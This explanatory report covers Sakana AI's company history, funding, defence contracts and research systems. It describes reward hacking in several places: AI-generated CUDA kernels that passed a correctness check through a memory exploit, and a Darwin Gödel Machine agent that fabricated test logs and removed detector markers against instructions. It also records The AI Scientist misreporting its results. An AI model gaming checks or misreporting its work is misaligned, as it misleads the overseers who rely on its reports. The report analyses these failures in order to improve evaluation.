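# Sakana AI and the AI Scientist

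## Sakana AI: founders, research ideas and funding

Sakana AI is an artificial-intelligence company in Tokyo. David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded it in July 2023, and within about a year investors valued it at more than $1 billion. Its best-known research is The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers without human editing. The company builds much of its AI with methods inspired by evolution and the collective behaviour of animals. It also sells software to Japanese banks and does contract research for the defence ministry.

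Accounts of Sakana AI's work often use a few technical terms. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and computer code. One example is Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. With Marlin, an agent that Sakana AI (2026) describes on its blog, a customer types in a research topic, and Marlin gathers sources, revises its hypotheses as it goes and writes a report. Evolutionary search means making variants of a solution, scoring them, keeping the best or most different ones, and repeating. For example, a trader might have a language model write twenty versions of a trading rule, test them on past prices, and have the model rewrite the best five. Benchmark gaming, also called reward hacking, means getting a high score by exploiting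 a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

Sakana AI's (2026) report on a symposium it held in Tokyo in October includes a good example of benchmark gaming from Ha's work about ten years ago. Ha was working on a simulated two-legged robot that had to reach a goal. When he penalised its body size and energy use, the program produced a small robot that walked like an insect. When he removed every limit, it produced a gigantic, brainless robot that fell towards the goal. Ha concludes that AI needs constraints before it needs a brain. An evaluator would add that the scoring rule had a loophole, which the size penalty happened to close.

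### The founders

Ha, Sakana's chief executive, studied engineering at the University of Toronto, then spent eight years at Goldman Sachs in Japan, where, according to Contrary Research, he became co-head of Japanese interest-rate trading. He later ran the Tokyo team of Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research groups. According to Firstpost, he also led research at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

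Ha's most relevant work to Sakana is "World Models", a 2018 paper with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Ha wanted a program that could drive a simulated racing car from the pixels on the screen, and he divided it into two networks. The world model learns a compressed picture of the scene and predicts what will happen next, and the controller chooses the actions. Once the predictions are good enough, the controller can practise on them instead of in the real game, which Ha and Schmidhuber called learning in a dream. Ha took this division from Schmidhuber's papers, which go back to 1990. Schmidhuber, who also co-wrote the 1997 paper on LSTM (a network design for long sequences), joined Sakana as chief scientific adviser in September 2026. Ha told the symposium that the company's current plan does not differ much from the old two-part design.

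Jones, the chief technology officer, co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Nearly all current language models use this design or a close relative. A standard Transformer compares each piece of a text with every other piece, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text 1,000 times longer needs about a million times as much computation. Schmidhuber gave that figure at the symposium as one reason data centres cost so much.

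Ito, the chairman, is the only founder without a research background. He began his career as a diplomat, and *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (杨, 2026) identifies him as a former Stability AI executive. Some short news items say the company was founded by "a researcher from Google and others", a description that fits Ha and Jones but not Ito. He now also heads the company's defence subsidiary.

### A school of fish

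*Sakana* is Japanese for fish. Sakana AI's *Announcing Our Series A* (2024) explains the company's logo as a school of fish that forms a coherent whole from simple rules. One red fish swims in a slightly different direction because, Ha says, a Japanese company with limited resources should not do what everybody else does. In its technical work, the company similarly prefers several smaller models that work together over a single enormous one.

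Sakana AI distinguishes two ways of combining models, which it calls "mixing to create" and "mixing to use". Evolutionary model merging is an example of the first. It builds a new model by combining the weights or layers of existing ones, without training from scratch. In the second, the models stay separate and a program assigns each part of a problem to one or more of them. The slogan about small fish doesn't fit this second kind well, because the pool includes some of the largest models other companies have trained. This approach saves Sakana money because those companies have already paid for the training, but it works only as long as they keep selling access or releasing their weights.

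Ha supports the preference for tight limits with examples from biology. He argues that today's AI grows through abundance, whereas animals evolved under scarcity, and evolution selects whatever does more with less. He also cites brains, language and culture. These examples are weak evidence about how to run an AI company. In the robot experiment, the size limit was part of the score, so the program had to respond to it. A limit on a company's budget only narrows what its researchers can try, and they may or may not find something clever among the remaining options.

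Jones also argues, from researchers' incentives, that the Transformer works so well that it has stifled the sort of research freedom that produced it. Sakana AI set out the reasoning in September in *Introducing Sakana AI's Frontier Intelligence Group* (2026). The popular components of current systems are good enough that small adjustments keep bringing progress, so most researchers adjust them. Yet the systems still state falsehoods with confidence, do badly in truly novel situations and use a great deal of energy, while animals learn continuously and from far less data. A better design may exist, but its first versions would probably score worse than a mature Transformer, so a researcher who needs good benchmark results this year will not work on it.

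Sakana's historical example is the neural network, which it says existed from the 1970s but overtook the alternatives across many fields only in the mid-2010s. This is a fair example of a good idea that looked bad for decades, but it doesn't show how often such ideas turn out well, because nobody tells the story of the ones that failed. Sakana's disagreement with those who would simply scale up the Transformer depends on whether more adjustment can fix the Transformer's remaining faults. Sakana hedges by saying that even if scale does lead to general intelligence, people would still want systems that learn as efficiently as the brain, in both data and energy.

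To address this, the company used that post to announce the Frontier Intelligence Group, a collective within Sakana. Its members get time for speculative work and explicit freedom to fail, and they are meant to prefer research that nobody else would do. One result is a method for training networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, the standard procedure for sending errors back through a network to correct its weights. Brains cannot use backpropagation, so the method may interest neuroscientists, but it is some way from rivaling the Transformer.

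The wider range of the company's research shows in five releases:

- Continuous Thought Machines, networks that give each artificial neuron its own small model and carry information in the timing between neurons.
- Transformer-squared, a method for language models that adapt themselves to the task at hand.
- AB-MCTS, a search procedure that lets several companies' models cooperate on one problem by trial and error.
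- TAID, a way to transfer knowledge from a large model to a small one, with which Sakana made TinySwallow-1.5B, a Japanese model that runs on a phone.
- ASAL, which uses large pretrained models to search automatically for lifelike behaviour in simulations.

### Investors and the planned listing

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | January 2024 | $30 million | – | Lux Capital, Khosla Ventures |
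| Series A | September 2024 | about ¥30 billion | over $1 billion | Nvidia, MUFG, SMBC, Mizuho, NEC, KDDI, Fujitsu |
| Series B, as first announced | November 2025 | ¥20 billion ($135 million) | ¥400 billion | MUFG, Khosla Ventures, Macquarie, Lux Capital, In-Q-Tel |
| Series B, with later investors | early 2026 | ¥32 billion ($200 million) in all | – | Google, Citi, Salesforce Ventures, Datadog |

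Published figures for the Series B differ because the round grew. eWeek's *Sakana AI Becomes Japan's Most Valuable Unicorn* gives the $135 million first announced, while Sakana AI's *We Raised 32 Billion Yen to Build Sustainable AI in Japan* gives the final total. Google, Citi, Salesforce's venture arm and the monitoring company Datadog invested after the first announcement, and each investment had its own press release.

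Many of Sakana's Japanese shareholders are also the kind of company it wants to sell to. Sacra's *Sakana Turns Investors Into Channels* treats this as the main achievement of the Series A, because large Japanese firms buy slowly and want a supplier they know, and a shareholder already knows Sakana. This is a sensible way to enter the market, but it makes praise from these customers somewhat less reliable. When the president of MUFG, Japan's largest bank, called the company's technology "world-class" in the Series B announcement, which SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted, he was speaking for both a shareholder and a client.

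In November 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that Sakana might list its shares in autumn 2027 at the earliest. According to 杨 (2026), who summarises the report in *消息称 Sakana AI 最早 2027 秋 IPO*, the company has appointed Goldman Sachs as adviser and would spend the proceeds on model development, hiring and sales. A day later Jiji Press (2026), in *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027*, cited informed sources as saying that preparations had begun and that the company was considering both Japanese and American exchanges. Sakana then replied on X that it had no plans to list in the near term, according to 王 (2026) in *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？*, a critical article from the Chinese news site Guancha. The article also reports Nikkei's suggestion that the listing could value Sakana above the online marketplace Mercari, at about ¥680 billion. The reports and the denial can both be true, since a listing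 a year away is arguably not near-term.

Preferred Networks, an older Tokyo AI company that designs its own chips, also wants to go public. Hsiao (2026) explains in *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO as Japan's AI chip ambitions outgrow private* that this is because manufacturing chips in volume now costs more than designing them. ELYZA and SB Intuitions, which build Japanese language models, belong to the telecoms groups KDDI and SoftBank respectively. Sakana, by contrast, has spread its ownership across dozens of investors, and so far it owns neither chips nor a large model trained from scratch.

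### Banks, ministries and defence

The large bank MUFG signed a multiyear partnership with Sakana in 2025, and the two have since begun testing an AI "lending expert" on real loan cases. The brokerage group Daiwa Securities is developing software with Sakana for its wealth-management staff, and SMBC, another large bank, has worked with Sakana on an application in which several agents draft client proposals. Trials on real cases can provide stronger evidence than a partnership, which shows only that a bank thinks the technology is worth trying, but someone outside the project would need to see the error rates.

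Sakana's own research gives some reason for caution about finance. EDINET-Bench tested language models on detecting accounting fraud and forecasting earnings from ten years of Japanese company reports. Even the leading models did only marginally better than logistic regression, a much older, simpler statistical method. They answered in a single turn, without tools, so agents built on later models may well do better.

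Sakana has finished a system for the communications ministry. It maps discussion on social media, helps judge whether claims are false and drafts countermeasures. The company's defence work became more visible in March 2025, when it won one of three awards at a competition that the US and Japanese defence establishments ran jointly for 60 companies, with entries on biodefence and disinformation. The defence ministry has since commissioned a study from Sakana of the AI functions that intelligence analysts need. Under a separate contract with the ministry's procurement agency, Sakana is researching how combining AI technologies could speed up observation, reporting and resource allocation. According to Jiji Press, its technology is also a candidate for the domestic AI model that the government plans to use in the systems of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military.

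On November 27, 2026 the company set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, under Ito, and declared defence and intelligence one of its core businesses. It justified the move partly on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that Japan should develop, own and operate critical defence technology at home. But its shareholders include In-Q-Tel, the venture firm that invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, and in 2026 it took on a retired US admiral, Michael Rogers, and a former CIA station chief, Tom Moran, as senior advisers. Sovereignty here therefore cannot mean independence from the United States, though that may not be a drawback for a close American ally.

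### The turn to training its own models

Until 2026 Sakana was known mainly for research. That year it released several products, including a chatbot, a translation service and Marlin, and in September it started a sales team, as the team's head recounts in Sakana AI's *Taking Japan-Born AI Products to the World* (2026). The products are built on two model families. Fugu assigns parts of a task to a pool of different models, and Namazu adapts openly released models to Japanese language and business customs.

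Namazu has drawn the sharpest criticism. 王 points out that the main version is built on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, which is awkward for a company with the title of national champion. The smaller version, from November 2026, has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and is built on an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Sakana compared it with Nvidia's finished models from the same family on 25 benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a test of hard questions that require repeated web searches, Namazu Small scored 73.5, against 29.3 for Nvidia's model of the same size and 36.1 for one four times larger. On Japanese SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts without searching, it scored 8.0, against 9.2 and 24.9 for the same two Nvidia models. Sakana chose the benchmarks and reported the scores itself, but it would have had little reason to invent the weak SimpleQA result. Sakana's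 further training of Nvidia's base model greatly improved its searching and use of documents but did little for its recall of facts.

This is one argument for a company to do its own pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns from a vast body of text. Sakana announced at the October symposium that it would do so for a series of models provisionally named Sawara. Takuya Akiba, the chief scientist, presented the series as work of the company's Recursive Self-Improvement Lab. According to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026), pretraining of the small version begins in December 2026, its weights come out in spring 2027 if all goes well, and a larger version follows. The small model is for customers who want to run AI on their own machines, as a defence ministry or a bank might.

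The decision reverses the founding strategy. Ha told CNBC in November that the company had deliberately not spent its money on training large models when it started, because they lose value faster than almost any other asset in history. He has not withdrawn that view, but he says costs have fallen enough that training from scratch is gradually becoming feasible even for a company of Sakana's size. Lower costs don't make a model hold its value longer, so the commercial case for Sawara has to rest on control over the training data and a supply that no foreign company can cut off. Ha describes Japan's AI sovereignty in similar terms, dividing it into three parts: pretraining, adaptation to Japanese values, and the orchestration of outside models alongside the company's own. Sakana already sells adaptation and orchestration. 王 doubts that it can deliver pretraining on time, because that takes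 much more computing power, data and staff than adapting a finished model.

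## Benchmark and contest results for Sakana's evolutionary methods

To put off training its own large models, Sakana needed cheaper ways to get new abilities. Its first major attempt, in March 2024, was Evolutionary Model Merge. Hobbyists were already merging openly released models by hand, and their merged models filled the top places on a popular leaderboard, but they relied on guesswork to choose which models to merge and in what proportions. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used a search program to make those choices.

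### How the merging works

A model's weights are a list of numbers, so the simplest way to merge two models is to take a weighted average of their lists: θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ between 0 and 1. A more careful method uses the base model that both were trained from. Subtracting the base's weights from a specialised model's weights gives a "task vector", τ = θ − θ_base, which represents what the specialisation changed. Adding several task vectors to the base, each with its own multiplier, produces a model with some of each specialist's characteristics.

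Task vectors often interfere with each other because training may have moved the same weight in opposite directions in two specialist models. Akiba and colleagues combined two existing methods for reducing this interference. DARE sets a random share of each task vector to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. TIES discards the smallest changes, determines whether the remaining changes to each weight are mostly increases or decreases, and averages only those in that direction. This leaves two numbers to choose for each source model, which set how much of its task vector to keep and how heavily to count it.

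The search program, CMA-ES, draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, builds and scores a merged model for each, then shifts the distribution towards the settings that scored best. With three source models, it had only six numbers to tune and ran 1,000 trials.

The other half of the method changes the route that text takes through a network's layers, its successive stages, without changing the weights. After a layer of model A, the computation may jump to a layer of model B. With 64 layers to choose from and 60 steps, there are 65^60 possible routes, far too many to search. Early tests suggested that scrambled orders mostly hurt performance, so the team laid the layers out in sequence, repeated the sequence three times and let the search switch each of the 192 slots on or off. A layer tends to work poorly when its input comes from a layer that does not normally precede it,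 so the search also tunes a scaling factor for each jump. Removing those factors from a finished model reduced its performance by more than 20 percent.

### EvoLLM-JP

The team made EvoLLM-JP, a model that does mathematics in Japanese, by merging one Japanese model with two English mathematics models. All three descended from the French company Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. The test had 250 school-level word problems. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

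| Model | Parameters | Japanese maths, % correct | General Japanese, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 7 billion | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (English maths) | 7 billion | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (English maths) | 7 billion | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Layer route through Abel and Shisa Gamma | 10 billion | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Mixed weights of all three | 7 billion | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Mixed weights, then layer route | 10 billion | 55.2 | 66.2 |
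| GPT-3.5, for comparison | – | 50.4 | – |
| GPT-4, for comparison | – | 78.8 | – |

Mixing the weights gained 22 points over the best source model. Much of that ability was already present, since WizardMath gets 83.2% on the English version of such problems. In a second experiment, with 13-billion-parameter models, the researchers found cases where the mathematics model had reasoned correctly but in English, which counts as wrong under the marking rule. So the merge seems mainly to have made existing mathematical skill usable in Japanese. The further gain from 52.0 to 55.2 amounts to eight questions, too few to show that the layer route added anything.

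The search improved the score, since the same merging method scored only 35.2 with default settings. Ordinary further training on the 1,069 questions that had guided the search reached 43.2 at best, and it usually damaged the model's general Japanese. The researchers kept the search questions separate from the test questions, and they avoided a well-known public training set because the mathematics models had already been trained on it.

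The search may not have needed to be evolutionary. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of where good settings lie, gives competitive merges with far fewer evaluations when only mixing proportions need tuning. Even so, two widely used software packages have since adopted Sakana's method. The scores are now only of historical interest.

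### From weights to code

In June 2024, Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, applied a similar loop to formulas, which give a search more room for invention than six mixing numbers. Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. A formula called a loss function assigns each pair a penalty, which training tries to reduce. Experts had designed these formulas by hand. Here a language model proposed one and wrote the code for it, and the researchers trained a model with it, scored that model, and included the score in their next request.

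The best formula, DiscoPOP, blends a logistic penalty with an exponential one, shifting between them depending on the pair. When a model ranks a pair wrongly, the logistic penalty grows roughly in proportion to the size of the error, while the exponential penalty grows much faster. DiscoPOP also worked well on tasks that were not used in the search, so it is unlikely that the loop had merely found a quirk of one test.

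Loops of this kind take a lot of computation when each candidate needs a training run or a long calculation. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a general system for evolving programs that is designed to need fewer candidates. The system picks a mix of high-scoring and less explored programs as parents, rejects new programs that too closely resemble old ones before running them, and sends more requests to whichever language model has recently produced the most useful changes. It was tested on a circle-packing problem, where the goal is to find the best arrangement of circles inside a square. It beat the solution from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve after about 150 candidate programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. The problem is small, but anyone can use school geometry to check that the circles fit and don't overlap.

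ShinkaEvolve also helped Akiba and his friends in Team Unagi win the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest by improving the performance of code they had written by hand. The win is good evidence that the tool is useful to experts, but it doesn't show how well the tool would have done alone.

### A first place at AtCoder

ALE-Agent is Sakana's agent for optimisation contests, in which programs compete for the highest score on problems whose best possible answer is unknown. On December 14, 2025, it placed first against 804 human entrants, without human teammates, in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour event run by the Japanese contest company AtCoder. The task was to plan which machines to upgrade over 500 steps, where some machines make apples and others make more machines.

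The agent submitted nothing for two hours, then took first place in the provisional standings. After a close race with the eventual runner-up, it led from about two and a half hours in until the end. Sakana AI published the logs and comments from two AtCoder experts. The program used a common method. It built a reasonable plan greedily, then refined it with simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. Its advantage seems to have come from moves that rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem, had expected language models to do badly on it. After reading the logs, he still thought people were better at the greedy part, but the agent had tried far more variations than a person could.

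Those variations took 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google and cost about $1,300. When Sakana AI announced its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in 2026, it wrote that the agent had won by learning from its failures, "not by burning more inference". In the same announcement, it also credited "massive inference-time scaling", which fits the number of calls better. Learning from failures may have helped too, but Sakana has said it does not yet know which parts of the design mattered most.

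A live contest is stronger evidence than ALE-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench*, Sakana and AtCoder made the benchmark from 40 past contest problems. Old problems and their solutions are on the internet, so a language model may have been trained on them, and a developer who runs a benchmark in-house can repeat it, adjust the agent and publish the best run. Nochide's problem was new, AtCoder did the scoring, the contest ran only once, and the result would have been public whatever the agent's rank.

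ALE-Agent's victory came in a single contest, and scores in this format vary widely. *ALE-Bench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high performed at a rating of 791 on one past contest and 2,545 on another. ALE-Agent's record over all its live contests is therefore a better guide to its general level. *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, by Sakana AI, reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 entrants in May 2025. After its victory, its overall rating corresponded to 66th place among active users. AI systems have improved quickly since then. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system won an AtCoder final outright in 2026, solving five problems.

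### The AI CUDA Engineer

Ten months before that win, Sakana had made a serious mistake with a similar method. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips, which do most of the computing in AI. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on such a chip, and good kernels are hard to write. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, a report dated February 20, 2025, Lange, Prasad and colleagues presented a system that translated operations from PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, into kernels and then evolved the kernels for speed. They also released more than 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

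Sakana advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times, but the typical speedups in its report were much lower. On KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks, the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. The very large speedups came from a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix, for which the report gave speedups of 50 times or more. Such a speedup can be real but uninformative, because multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each row, and a program that first fills in all the zeros is very easy to beat.

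Other large speedups were false. The X user main_horse tested the published kernels and found that some had bypassed the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) remarked that the system had in effect graded its own work. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts failed to reproduce the claimed speeds.

The flaw was in how the test handled memory. Such a test runs the original operation and the new kernel and compares their outputs. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, describes a common trick in which the kernel does nothing. The kernel passes because the test reads its output from reused memory that still holds a correct answer. Since doing nothing takes almost no time, the measured speedup is enormous.

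By February 22 Sakana had posted a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. Sakana thanked main_horse and acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". David Ha then told Nikkei Asia, according to Techmeme's summary, that preliminary results pointed to a speed gain of 10% to 100%. The revised report kept the 50-fold speedups in its abstract and listed the exploit among the limitations. In that section the team also said it had kept KernelBench's tasks unchanged to allow a simple comparison, although the evaluation group METR had already removed trivial and abnormal tasks for its own study. The team said it had checked its top kernels for exploits, but that check was evidently too weak, and a hundredfold gain over a mature library should have made the team suspect its timing measurements.

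In September 2025 the company published a stricter test in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). An improved version of its system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding tasks with known loopholes reduced the average to 1.49 times. Some kernels that exploited loopholes had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. Besides the memory trick, a kernel could skip steps that happened not to affect the result, or work only on the exact input used in the test.

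The new benchmark, robust-kbench, varies the starting values and input sizes and includes the backward pass, which a network needs only in training. Under these conditions, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. Some kernels lost their advantage on input sizes not used in the search, while those for a block of an image-recognition network kept it. These figures are far more believable than February's, partly because the paper also includes unfavorable results.

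Sakana's system was not unusual in finding such loopholes. *Kevin* (2025), which presents a rival kernel-writing model, describes reward hacking as prevalent in this kind of work. The model sometimes copied the reference code instead of writing a kernel, until its developers added strict rules against it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025 Sakana and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia published the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that evolves its own program, unlike the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved programs for other people to use. It is named after the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically never available, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the changed agent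 solves more programming problems.

The process starts with one simple agent made up of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scorers that have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only the software around Claude evolves. The model's weights never change, and people fixed the rules for choosing parents in advance.

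After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and the researchers used subsets of up to 200 tasks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made many of the same changes, such as replacing a particular string in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts and picking the best.

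Two control experiments suggest that the design matters. Progress soon slowed when the original agent wrote every modification, and one bad change held back all later versions when the system kept only its latest version. In the main run, the line of descent to the best agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which extends this approach by guiding its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.

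The 50% score slightly overstates the agent's ability, because the same tasks helped to select it. The transfer tests are more convincing. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved only on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. Evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score much less, from 20.0% to 24.5%. At the time, closed commercial systems scored higher on SWE-bench. The run took about two weeks.

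Zhang and colleagues also reported that when the model's input grew very long, it sometimes wrote what looked like the record of a successful test run without having run any tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* adds that the agent later treated this record as evidence that its changes had passed. Such a record misleads the agent and anyone reading its logs, but it doesn't help faulty code pass the benchmark's own tests.

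The researchers then tried to use the machine to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't run. They scored agents with a detector that relied on markers the software inserted whenever a tool ran. Over 150 rounds, one line of agents improved to 1.67 out of 2 without tampering with the scoring. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector could no longer detect false claims. The researchers discovered this by reading the archive's record of code changes.

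### When the score can be trusted

All these projects used much the same loop and differed mostly in how they were scored. A merged model could answer the mathematics test but not change it. ALE-Agent submitted its programs to AtCoder, which controlled the scoring. The false kernels ran on the same chip as the test and could reach its memory, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit the code that produced the evidence about its own honesty. A more powerful search tries more candidates, so it is more likely to find any loophole in the scoring, as with Ha's giant falling robot.

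Hiding the scoring program helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's checking functions and found that cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible, but the perfect-scoring agent defeated the detector without seeing them. Held-out tests are a better safeguard, since a trick that fools one test often fails on another. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured the problem by letting agents optimise against one set of tasks and scoring the resulting code on another. Publishing the candidates also helps, since main_horse could expose the false kernels only because Sakana had released them.

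Sakana now lists "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" among the failures it has seen. It calls such problems central to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones. These failures are harder to catch when the product is a research paper, because there is no equivalent of checking that the circles don't overlap.

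## The AI Scientist: how it works and how its makers tested it

Sakana AI released The AI Scientist in August 2024, two months after DiscoPOP, in which a language model had proposed and coded new training formulas. The new system was meant to do a machine-learning researcher's whole job, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. Sakana built it with Jakob Foerster's group at Oxford and Jeff Clune's at the University of British Columbia (UBC). Chris Lu, who worked at both Oxford and Sakana, conceived the system and wrote the first working version. The main paper on the system appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, and six of its eight authors are employees of Sakana or consultants to it. Clune, the principal investigator, takes no money from the company.

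### A run of the template-based version

The 2024 version needs a template, a small working program that people wrote (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *The AI Scientist*, 2024). One template trains a miniature language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes.

A language model proposes variations on the ideas in a growing archive, much as in evolutionary search. It writes an experiment plan for each idea and scores the idea out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops the idea if it finds a close match. The scores are not very informative. In one published sequence, the model's first seven ideas all got 8 or 9 for interest.

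Next, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template to run up to five experiments. If a script crashes or runs for more than two hours, Aider gets the error message and can try up to four more times. After each experiment, Aider writes notes in a journal and plans the next. It then fills in a blank conference paper section by section from the notes and plots, and the system searches for references for up to 20 rounds. Finally, the Automated Reviewer, a separate part of the system, scores the paper. The whole process costs about $15 a paper.

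With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four language models the team tried, only 81 of 154 ideas became finished papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), another version of the *Nature* paper, reports these figures in its long supplement.

The supplement also examines one finished paper, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The AI Scientist split such a network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, and tested it on simple patterns of points. The main numbers in the paper matched the experiment logs, and the error on a dinosaur-shaped pattern fell by 12.8%. On another pattern the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper reported as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong graphics chips, and because of a coding mistake,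 the detail branch received no more detail than the other one. Yamada and colleagues compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it worked.

### From a sequence to a tree

The template-based version tended to run short-sighted experiments because each one built on the last. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) introduced the template-free version, which writes its own starting code and divides the work into four stages. It gets a basic prototype running, tunes the settings, carries out the main research, and then removes or varies parts of the method to test which ones matter.

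Each stage is a search through a tree of scripts. The system runs a script and has a vision model inspect the charts. If the script crashes, or the charts are misleading or badly labelled, the system marks the script as buggy. In each round it picks several scripts to develop in parallel, each either a buggy one to repair or a promising one to improve. When a stage ends, a language model picks the best script, and the next stage starts from there. The system also repeats selected experiments with different random starting values to measure how much the results vary. Each script can run for up to an hour, and a whole paper takes from several hours to about 15.

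The *Nature* paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), shows the tree from a real run. Its topic was shortcuts in learning. For example, if most 3s in a set of handwritten digits are red, a network can learn to recognise red instead of the shape of a 3, and it will fail when the colours change. The system's idea was to slow the learning of certain weights so that the network would rely less on such easy features. The first script built a set of digits with a colour bias. Later scripts fixed a training crash, tuned the strength of the slowing, and rebalanced the data so that every combination of colour and digit had examples. Others added photographs of celebrities' faces and of water birds, two standard tests for shortcuts. The last stage varied details such as the length of the warm-up period.

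The supplement includes records from a similar run, which tested a different remedy for colour shortcuts. These records show how an error can enter a long automated process. In the third stage, every method, including ordinary training, scored 100% on the two simpler datasets, so those tests could not distinguish between them. On the third dataset, ordinary training scored 80.9% on the group of images it handled worst, while a variant called Multi-Scale scored 71.1%, the lowest of the four methods. Yet the automatic summary of the charts described the "strengths of the Multi-Scale approach" in improving robustness. The correct numbers were in the same record, so a later step could have caught the mistake, but someone who read only the summary would wrongly believe that Multi-Scale had improved robustness.

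### The Automated Reviewer

The team built the Automated Reviewer so that they could judge hundreds of papers without reading them all. In the current version, OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews of each paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and merges them into one decision. The team tested the reviewer on papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances.

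The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer judges correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Reviewer and papers | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 17% | 52% |
| 2024 version, ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 31% | 39% |
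| Current version, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 45% | 17% |
| Current version, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 52% | 17% |
| Always reject, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because they came out after o4-mini's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the decisions. It still matched the human figure on them.

People and the Automated Reviewer get similar scores but make opposite errors. The human committees rejected about half of the good papers and accepted few bad ones, while the Automated Reviewer accepted most of the good papers and nearly half of the bad ones. ICLR had accepted about 35% of the older papers in the test, and the Automated Reviewer would have accepted about 58%. Its plain accuracy was no better than that of a program that rejects everything. That comparison is a bit harsh, since such a program is useless and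 balanced accuracy is designed to penalize it. But a filter for machine-written papers has to reject bad ones, and the Automated Reviewer is weakest at this.

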